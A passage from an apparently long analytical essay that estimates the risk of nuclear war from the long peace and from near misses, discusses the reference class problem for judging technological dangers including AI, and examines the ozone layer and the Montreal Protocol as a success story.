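The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for supervolcanoes, because even a very large nuclear war would probably have left many survivors. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, the blogger jefftk (2013) pointed out that any bias would then depend only on how much a war would have reduced today's population. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the theory that fear of retaliation keeps the peace.) If a war would have halved the present population and the chance of avoiding it was 50%, two-thirds of the possible observers would look back on peace. That would be a mild distortion, and on Thomas's view nobody should correct for it.

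Survival is evidence that the danger was lower than it might have been. *Anthropics made easy?* gives a short proof. People were more likely to survive the Cold War if it was safe than if it was dangerous, so by Bayes's theorem their survival makes it more likely that it was safe.

If the risk of nuclear war is *r* every year, the chance of going 81 years without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>81</sup>.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years |
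|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 78% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 92% |

Avoiding nuclear war for this long is about five times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as if it is 3%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now give the 1% figure a probability of about 84%. A 3% risk is still possible, since it would leave an 8% chance of avoiding war for this long. That chance falls below 5% only when the yearly risk is above 3.6%.

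The evidence is much weaker for lower risks. Going 81 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%. Yet over the next 50 years, the chance of war is about one in 20 at the lower risk and two in five at the higher. An optimist who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely needs some reason besides the 81 years.

The risk has certainly not been the same every year. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis made October 1962 unusually dangerous. But survival is evidence about the total risk over the period, and not much about when the risk was high. For example, a 30% risk of nuclear war in one year and 0.2% in each of the other 80 would give a 60% chance of avoiding one, which is better than the chance at a steady 1% a year. So we can't conclude from the long peace that the famous crises were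 harmless.

### Four near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but did not. Historians know a lot about four near misses but still disagree about how dangerous each was.

After American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. He put the odds of war with the Soviets at between one in three and one in two, according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016), an article about how serious the threat really was. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted a way out and found one. More recent histories suggest that the two men were not in full control of events, though many analysts once thought they were. For example, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that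 the captain had wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and that a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have questioned this account.

**The Petrov alarm, 1983.** Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high tension at the time. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, Petrov had a "funny feeling" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported a false alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *The Man Who Saved the World* credits him with possibly preventing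 an all-out nuclear war.

That assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles on receiving a warning. A specialist on Russian nuclear forces argues that the Soviet Union instead planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In that case, Petrov's superiors would probably have waited even if he had told them the attack was real.

Six weeks later, in the 1983 exercise Able Archer, NATO officers practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces responded with an unprecedented alert. Kaplan (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* that newly declassified documents showed the superpowers had come closer to nuclear war than historians had realized. According to American intelligence, a Soviet air force commander in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

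Sceptics reply that the Able Archer exercise does not appear in the relevant records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee. Several senior officials also later denied knowing of any plan to strike first. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev could not remember Able Archer, although he remembered the larger series of exercises around it as dangerous. This evidence is not decisive, because some Politburo records are still secret, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital and may have discussed the matter there without anyone taking notes. The alert was real, but nobody has shown that the leaders in Moscow expected an attack.

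On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts treat this as the closest call since the Cold War. Others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated, and note that relations with the United States were fairly good and that the rocket was soon seen to be heading away from Russia.

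### Luck or working safeguards

Chatham House, the London think tank, examined cases like these in a 2014 report and concluded that the world had been lucky. It found that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions by making their own decisions, often against the rules. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed the alleged close calls since 1945 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful, and that even the worst incidents had been "not-so-close". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, a historian's critique of nuclear alarmism, likewise argues that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was probably the Cuban crisis.

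Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened next. If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors, the general staff and Andropov could each still have stopped a launch. If four such barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all four fail together once in 10,000 alarms. But they may not be independent. A false reading that convinces one officer can convince the next, and in a crisis everyone is already expecting an attack. If the last three barriers failed whenever the first did, the chance of all four failing would be one in ten.

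It also matters whether another officer would have acted as Petrov did. If most would have, his judgement was part of a working safeguard, even though no rule required it. If most would have followed procedure and passed on the alarm, the world was lucky that he was on duty.

The surviving evidence is also biased. Bennett notes in *Historical Case Study* that governments have very strong reasons to hide nuclear close calls, while the people involved sometimes exaggerate them. In late 1989 the East German secret police shredded many of their files but kept those that made their agents look competent or showed them as peacemakers. This could leave historians with too many stories of capable officers who prevented nuclear war. The United States officially recognizes 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the real number is probably in the hundreds,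 according to Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about near misses.

Psychological experiments help explain why people draw opposite lessons from the same events. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, work that Schneier (2015) discusses in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risks, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

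An optimist who lists Cuba among the successes uses the first description, and Chatham House uses the second. The experiments do not show which is right about nuclear weapons, because they concerned near misses that ended well by chance. Tertrais thinks the nuclear ones mostly ended well because people were careful. If so, some extra confidence would be reasonable.

### Turning near misses into a probability

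Several writers have tried to estimate the risk of war from near misses. The obvious method is to guess the probability that each one would have led to war, then combine the guesses. One podcast host said she would have given many of the famous cases a 25% chance of war, until she noticed that this implied a surprising amount of luck. With ten such cases, the chance of avoiding war every time would be about 6%. Either the world was very lucky or, more probably, most of the guesses were too high.

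Safety studies in several industries found between 50 and 100 near misses for every accident. The essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* applies the 100-to-1 ratio to global risks. It assumes about one near miss a year and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

The essay itself reports other industrial ratios of 300, 600 and even 3,000 to one, depending on the industry and on what counts as a near miss. A reader worked out how much this matters for the risk of a nuclear winter. The reader assumed that 63 years of each century would be spent in a cold war. With one near miss a year in those years and a ratio of 100 to one, the expected number of nuclear winters is 0.63 per century. With one near miss every ten years and a ratio of 3,000 to one, it is 0.0021, or 300 times lower. (The reader called the first figure a 63% chance, but the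 chance of at least one is about 47%, since some centuries would have more than one.)

The ratio is also not specific to nuclear weapons. A factory can calculate its own ratio because it has had both accidents and near misses, but nobody can do this for nuclear war, which has not happened since 1945. Survival since then does not settle what the ratio is. With one near miss a year and a ratio of 100 to one, the yearly risk of nuclear war would be 1%, and the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be 44%.

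Finding more near misses also does not necessarily mean that the total risk was higher, because surviving more of them suggests that each was less likely to end in war. Bennett counts 13 close calls involving the possible accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If each had carried a risk of more than about 21%, the chance of escaping all 13 would have been below 5%. If secrecy has hidden nine out of ten cases and there were really 130, the same calculation lowers the limit for each to about 2.3%. In both cases, the upper limit on the expected number of wars is about three.

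More careful methods break the path from an alarm to a war into steps. One is probabilistic risk assessment, which Martin Hellman covers in a chapter of a book on the risk of nuclear war by Scouras, Bennett and colleagues. Engineers use it for rare accidents in complex systems. They estimate how often a chain of events starts and multiply that by the probability of each further step. As a crude example, Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, so one such crisis in 81 years gives a yearly risk of 0.4% to 0.6%. But that is the risk of any war between the superpowers, and it depends on a single crisis and a frightened president's guess.

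Bennett thinks case studies are unlikely to produce a clear figure for the risk, though they can help set a lower limit and show which paths to war deserve more attention. A record of false alarms alone would leave out the 12 occasions he lists when leaders considered using nuclear weapons deliberately, including the Korean War, the siege of French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and the Middle East crisis of 1973.

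### How to score nuclear war

Of the four outcome categories, "unresolved" fits nuclear war best. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, so "prevented" could apply only if the case starts after August 1945. Even then the label would be doubtful, because nuclear-armed states still have roughly 12,000 warheads, and 81 years without nuclear war is too short a period to tell with any confidence whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%.

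Some control over the use of nuclear weapons does seem to exist. Since 1945, leaders have repeatedly considered using them and decided against it, including in wars against countries that had none. A pessimist might still call the case a failure because of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries is a separate danger that needs its own assessment.

Changing the score to "prevented" would require evidence that the risk itself had become very small, such as arsenals too small to destroy a country or launch procedures that a false alarm could not trigger. Another decade without nuclear war would add little evidence, because the chance of one is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%.

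## How to draw up a fair list of hard technological risks

Nuclear war is only one case. To estimate how often people manage hard technological risks, researchers need a list of them, and which risks they include can largely determine the estimate before they judge how well any were managed.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn gave an example of the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira is bad for nine out of ten English people but good for nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

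Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the base rate differs between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if doctors had records of enough of them. But anyone who keeps narrowing the class ends up with Smith as its only member. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that denying that probabilities are frequencies does not avoid the problem, because the main rival theories of probability face versions of it.

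Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. AI is an individual case, and it can be classed as software or as a technology that rival states want for their armed forces. Past dangers of those two kinds may have very different records.

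### Why past cases help with railways

In some fields the problem is tolerable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, which guessed it needed another 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

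Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this use of past cases the "outside view", in contrast to the "inside view", which starts from the details of the plan. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described a method based on it, reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Of the 172 completed road projects Flyvbjerg used, 80% had gone over budget by no more than 32%. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget would therefore add 32% to their estimate for a road, or 57% for a railway. When consultants applied the method to a planned Edinburgh tram line in 2004, they estimated its cost at £400 million, compared with the promoters' estimate of about £320 million.

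The method suits roads and railways because there are many of them and planners keep making the same mistakes. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. Survivorship bias can still affect the comparison, though, because all 172 road projects had been completed, so the class leaves out any so troubled that the builders gave up. Kahneman's expert gave a better answer because he remembered the teams that never finished.

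Flyvbjerg acknowledges that unfamiliar technologies are harder. There are no past fusion power plants to learn from, so forecasters combine records from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). The forecast depends heavily on which records they use. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports an average cost overrun of 120% for nuclear power plants and 159% for the Olympic Games, while Flyvbjerg's average for roads was about 20%. A fusion plant with a budget of £10 billion would cost £22 billion with the average overrun for nuclear plants, but £12 billion with the average for roads.

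### Reference class tennis

Arguments about AI have the same trouble in a worse form. In 2010 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He and others had been arguing about whether AI that improves itself would transform the world, and each had a favourite set of precedents:

- A blogger called taw compared the idea with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true.
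- The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had sped up growth. He extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two.
- Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, after which nothing went on as before.

Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another reference class. He thought the outside view was reliable only when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, as when students predict when they will finish their homework. Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He suggested comparing how well each way of classifying things had worked in the past.

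Yudkowsky's test works well for homework, but a mixed list of technological dangers can pass it too easily. Sleeping pills, refrigerants and hydrogen bombs have so little in common that AI may well differ from them no more than they differ from one another. Even so, an average over such different things is a poor guide to any one of them.

A reference class can also go out of date. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that Hanson would compare AI with supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted a lot, so it no longer belongs in that class.

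Fixing the rules in advance stops people from choosing cases because of how they ended, but it does not prove that a class is the right one for AI.

### Starting from lists made before the outcomes

A fair list starts with a sampling frame that does not depend on outcomes. Mazur's collection of health alarms nearly met this standard, but most of the cases Hansen and colleagues studied came from critics of regulation.

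The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects unheeded warnings about real dangers, including asbestos, radiation, damage to the ozone layer and the hormone drug DES. But its editors had little reason to include a danger that officials dealt with promptly, and the same is true of its 2013 sequel.

A list drawn from treaties leaves out any danger on which states never managed to agree, even though treaties look like a more neutral source. For example, the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* covers 23 international environmental regimes, the agreements and institutions through which states manage a shared problem, and all of them rest on binding agreements. Reviews of treaty research have a similar gap, because they find only treaties that somebody studied. Even a much more careful search than most has this limit. One reviewer told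 Nautilus, in *Do international treaties work*, that his team had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, and that treaties had "mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

Expert warnings from a given year make a better sampling frame. *Man's Impact on the Global Environment* (1970) presents a month-long assessment of global environmental problems by a group of scientists and other specialists. They covered carbon dioxide, particles in the air, supersonic aircraft, DDT, mercury, oil spills, fertilizer runoff and several other topics. They also dismissed as a "nonproblem" the popular fear that burning fuel would use up the oxygen in the air. They could not know how the other problems would turn out. A researcher could follow every danger they named to the present day, as Elton, Gruber and Blake did with their mutual funds.

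Their list has large gaps too. They left out direct effects on health, such as those of asbestos and cigarettes, and did not discuss chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which turned out to destroy ozone. They did consider whether exhaust from supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer, but thought the effect would be insignificant. Someone who used only this list would miss CFCs, the optimists' favourite success, and would have to score dangers that both sides of the AI debate rarely mention, such as fertilizer runoff.

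Several lists from different fields and decades would fill some of the gaps. SCOPE's *Environmental problems*, from an international committee of scientists, could be one. It recommended early measurements of pollutants in the stratosphere, because small emissions there could build up. Medicine, weapons and computing would need their own lists. No combination would include dangers that experts failed to foresee, so the resulting rate would apply only to dangers that somebody had warned about, which include AI.

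### Deciding which dangers qualify

Next, researchers need to decide which dangers on those lists are hard technological risks. Each criterion sounds clear but is hard to apply in some cases.

A risk counts as human in origin if it would not exist on anything like the same scale without the technology. Antibiotic resistance qualifies because heavy use of the drugs made it far more common, even though bacteria could resist antibiotics long before doctors used them. An asteroid strike would not qualify.

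A reasonable threshold for scale is that informed people at the time thought the danger could kill or seriously injure at least 10,000 people, or do comparable lasting damage. The threshold has to be for possible harm, because one for actual harm would exclude every danger that people prevented. For example, germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways that their descendants can inherit, has so far produced only three known children. It still qualifies if mistakes could spread through many families over generations, which is debatable.

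Tobacco does not meet the criterion of technical difficulty, because ending cigarette sales required no new invention. It qualifies for the list only if controlling it required cooperation between rivals.

Whether tobacco required rival parties to cooperate depends on who counts as a rival. A cigarette company that stopped selling would have lost its customers to competitors, and governments wanted the tax revenue. If "rival parties" means only hostile states, tobacco does not qualify. It seems better to include companies, since competition between them is also part of the worry about AI. Cooperation was relatively easy in civil aviation because every airline suffers when passengers are afraid to fly, but aviation still qualifies because making aircraft safe took so much engineering.

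### When solved problems look easy

Difficulty is the criterion most likely to distort the list, because people judge it after they know what happened. In 1970, *Man's Impact on the Global Environment* described nuclear power as the only possible alternative to fossil fuels for industry and commerce, and said that no existing electric vehicle could meet society's needs on a wide scale. Solar power and electric cars are now ordinary. If countries stop emitting carbon dioxide, people may say that climate change was never a hard problem.

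Suppose a list has 20 dangers, 10 of which people controlled. If coders then remove 5 of the controlled ones on the grounds that they were easy, the success rate falls from 50% to 33%. An optimist can cheat in the other direction by classifying the failures as political problems rather than technological ones.

Researchers who compared treaty regimes tried to avoid this by rating each problem as the parties had seen it. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, report the results of one such project. When institutions were strong and the problem was well understood and not "malign" (roughly, the parties' interests did not clash badly), the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (95%). When institutions were weak and the problem was malign and poorly understood, they were 1 to 8 (11%). The project had only 37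 usable cases, and coders who knew how a case had ended may have remembered the failures as more difficult. But if the true gap is even half as large, a success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems were.

A safer method is to judge difficulty only from documents written before the outcome. One group of coders would read the documents and decide which dangers were hard to address, and a different group would score what happened.

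### Whether "nuclear" is one case or five

Nuclear technology could count as one danger or as at least five: war, the spread of weapons to more countries, fallout from tests, reactor accidents and waste. Suppose a list has ten dangers, people controlled five of them, and nuclear technology is among the other five. Splitting it into five uncontrolled dangers lowers the success rate from 50% to 36%.

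The regimes database shows how finely a single case can be split. Its researchers divided the ozone regime into five parts, then divided two of those into the periods before and after 1990, which made seven elements. Breitmeier and colleagues report that the same procedure produced 92 elements across all 23 regimes, and 172 sets of codes because two experts coded most elements. This is reasonable for studying how treaties work, but it would be misleading in a count of dangers overcome because the ozone layer would count as seven successes.

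A workable rule is to count two dangers separately if people could control one while failing to control the other, and controlling each would take different measures. By this rule, war and proliferation are separate cases, while ozone depletion is a single case even though diplomats amended the treaty several times.

### Scoring the outcomes

Coders have to decide whether each warning was true before they use the four outcome categories. Optimists cite the year 2000 bug as a danger that people overcame, but edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency saw it as a possible example of needless precaution.

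Coders also need a definition of major harm, such as 1,000 deaths or serious injuries, and a rule for dangers that went away by themselves. Scientists in 1970 worried about a projected fleet of 500 supersonic airliners, but British Airways and Air France flew only 14 Concordes, largely because the aircraft cost so much to run. Counting this danger as "prevented" would give people credit for a result that was largely due to fuel prices. Coders should count a danger as prevented only if there is evidence that somebody acted because of it, and should exclude dangers that went away without such evidence from the success rate.

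The choice of cut-off date can change a danger's score. Until November 2018, germline editing looked like a danger that scientists had prevented by agreeing not to do it. Then the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The regimes database used 1998 as the end point for every case, which at least stopped its researchers from choosing a flattering year for each one. But recent dangers have had less time to end, so it would also help to compare dangers at the same age, say 30 years after the first serious warning.

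Finally, at least two people should score each case independently. The database did this for most regimes, using experts who had studied them for years. Such experts know the facts but may be fond of their subjects, so it would be wise to pair each with an outsider. Agreement between scorers is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each called 60% of cases successes at random would still agree 52% of the time.

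### An illustrative list

The 14 dangers below illustrate the criteria. They are not a fair sample, because most are famous from arguments about technology and many have well-known outcomes. Climate change is the only one that the 1970 study treats separately.

| Danger | What control mainly takes | Awkward point |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cooperation | Separate from proliferation |
| Nuclear proliferation | Cooperation | Can grow worse without a war |
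| Ozone depletion | Both | One case despite several treaties |
| Climate change | Both | Seemed harder to solve in 1970 than now |
| Leaded petrol | Both | Harm spread thinly over many people |
| Asbestos | Both | Harm appears decades after exposure |
| Tobacco | Cooperation | Depends on who counts as a rival |
| Antibiotic resistance | Both | Technology speeds up a natural process |
| Laboratory accidents | Both | Incomplete records |
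| Year 2000 bug | Technical work | Possible false alarm |
| Recombinant DNA | Both | Possible false alarm |
| Civil aviation | Technical work | One case, not one per crash |
| Unsafe medicines | Technical work | Outcomes differed between countries |
| Germline editing | Cooperation | Little harm so far |

Four of these are simple enough to score briefly.

**Recombinant DNA** counts as prevented, with low confidence. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. No known disaster followed. Later research suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than people had feared, so a strict coder could call this a false alarm. But the official American guidelines that followed the conference banned some plainly dangerous work, such as putting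 genes for botulinum toxin into bacteria.

Civil aviation counts as a risk that was ended late, because thousands of people died in crashes before engineers, airlines and regulators made flying very safe. The statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that the risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of that improvement came from investigating crashes.

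**Unsafe medicines** count as a risk that was ended late, because governments required much stricter testing of new drugs only after thalidomide had injured some 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve thalidomide, so a list that counted each country separately would include an American success. Medicines still injure people, but regulators have avoided another disaster of the same kind and size.

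Germline editing is an unresolved case. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019, and nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child since the three from his experiments. That suggests bans in many countries have some effect. But the technique is becoming easier to use, and a secret attempt could go unnoticed for years.

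## The ozone layer as the favourite success story

Ozone depletion is the example optimists cite first, and Pinker and Buterin both use it. The usual reply is that this problem was easier than most, because there were few companies to regulate and cheap substitutes were available, so solving it is weak evidence about harder problems. That is partly right, but government action created several of the conditions that now make the problem look easy.

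### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts.

Around 1928, Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had earlier put lead into petrol, helped develop gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The British scientist James Lovelock found them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and he and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard".

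A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. That oxygen atom then combines with a free one to form more ordinary oxygen, which releases the chlorine unchanged. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it from the cycle.

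### From spray cans to a treaty

The first cuts in CFC use were in spray cans, because these could work without CFCs. American consumers began to avoid spray cans soon after the 1974 paper, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway acted at about the same time, while the European Community settled for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols. World production of CFCs fell for several years, then climbed again as industry used more of them in refrigeration, foam and electronics.

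Meanwhile, the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued emissions to destroy about 16% of the world's ozone in the long run. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay now fell every spring to more than a third below its level in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded it, but its software had flagged the very low readings as probable errors.

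The models had left out clouds in the stratosphere. In winter, a ring of strong wind called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica, and the trapped air gets cold enough for these clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that do not harm ozone, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade and to freeze their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. Those cuts alone would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 to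 end their production.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment avoids 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

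### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. The amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, sponsored by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which projects that under current policies ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 assessment may revise these dates. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment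 of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. It also quotes the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 3 to 5 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

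A gap in the treaty is a more lasting problem. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators allowed this because experts thought that only about 0.5% of the material would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical leak at 3.6% and found that feedstock use had risen by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If that leakage continues, they calculate, chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. (Ozone itself should recover sooner there, which is why WMO's date for most of the world is earlier.)

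Seven years is a modest delay, but part of the cause fits poorly with Buterin's picture of each technology solving the problems of the last. Carbon tetrachloride, one of the leaking feedstocks, is used to make the refrigerants that replace HFCs, which themselves replaced earlier substitutes for CFCs.

### Advantages that existed before the treaty

Few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the American company that sold them as Freon, made about a quarter of the world's supply and about half of America's. It could also afford to lose the business, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A government that wanted to limit CFCs therefore had to deal with only a handful of large chemical companies, most of which could expect to sell the substitutes.

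The costs were also low compared with the benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this the centre of his comparison with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) he set official American estimates for the ozone treaty, made in the late 1980s, beside economists' estimates for Kyoto:

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
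|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined, so it had no reason to wait for the others. It signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases but never ratified it.

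Neither estimate of benefits is reliable. The ozone figure consists mostly of skin cancer deaths that the treaty would prevent up to 2165, and the Kyoto figure comes from a model with much lower climate damages than many economists now accept. But even if the ozone figure were a hundred times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. Officials also made that estimate around the time of the signing, so it doesn't depend on hindsight.

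China and India had much less to gain from the treaty and did not sign it in 1987. They expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, and most of their citizens have darker skin, which gives some protection against skin cancer.

Ozone loss is also reversible, because sunlight keeps making new ozone and the chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere. But CFC-12, one of the two most common CFCs, lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so a generation that stopped all emissions at once would still have lived with the ozone hole for the rest of its life.

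### Advantages that governments created

Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were cheap and already on sale in the 1970s, but those for use in refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics were mostly unavailable. DuPont began looking for them after 1974 but cut the research back around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if it had a reason to make them. They would cost more than CFCs, and few customers would buy them without regulation.

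DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs only after the treaty was signed, though its change of position is sometimes described as having cleared the way for the treaty. The company had publicly supported some international limit in 1986, but on 4 March 1988, almost six months after the signing, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would end production altogether. By then the treaty had guaranteed a market for substitutes, which made the decision much less costly.

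The economist Scott Barrett gave more credit to the treaty's design. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argued that it changed what each country stood to gain by joining. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and stop importing products containing CFCs from them. Each new member left the outsiders with a smaller market, so the pressure to join grew. The threat of these restrictions worked so well that members rarely had to impose them. Kyoto had no comparable penalty, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target.

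Payments brought the poorer countries into the agreement. In 1990 the richer members set up the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Even the panel's upper figure is less than $600 million a year, which is very little for a worldwide industrial change.

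Sunstein's and Barrett's explanations are largely compatible, since good treaty design mattered but favourable economics made that design possible. A threat to stop trade is credible only if the countries making it could bear the consequences, and they could easily do without some imported refrigerators. Making nearly anything involves burning fossil fuel, so a similar ban for carbon dioxide would hurt the countries that imposed it.

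### How hard the problem looked beforehand

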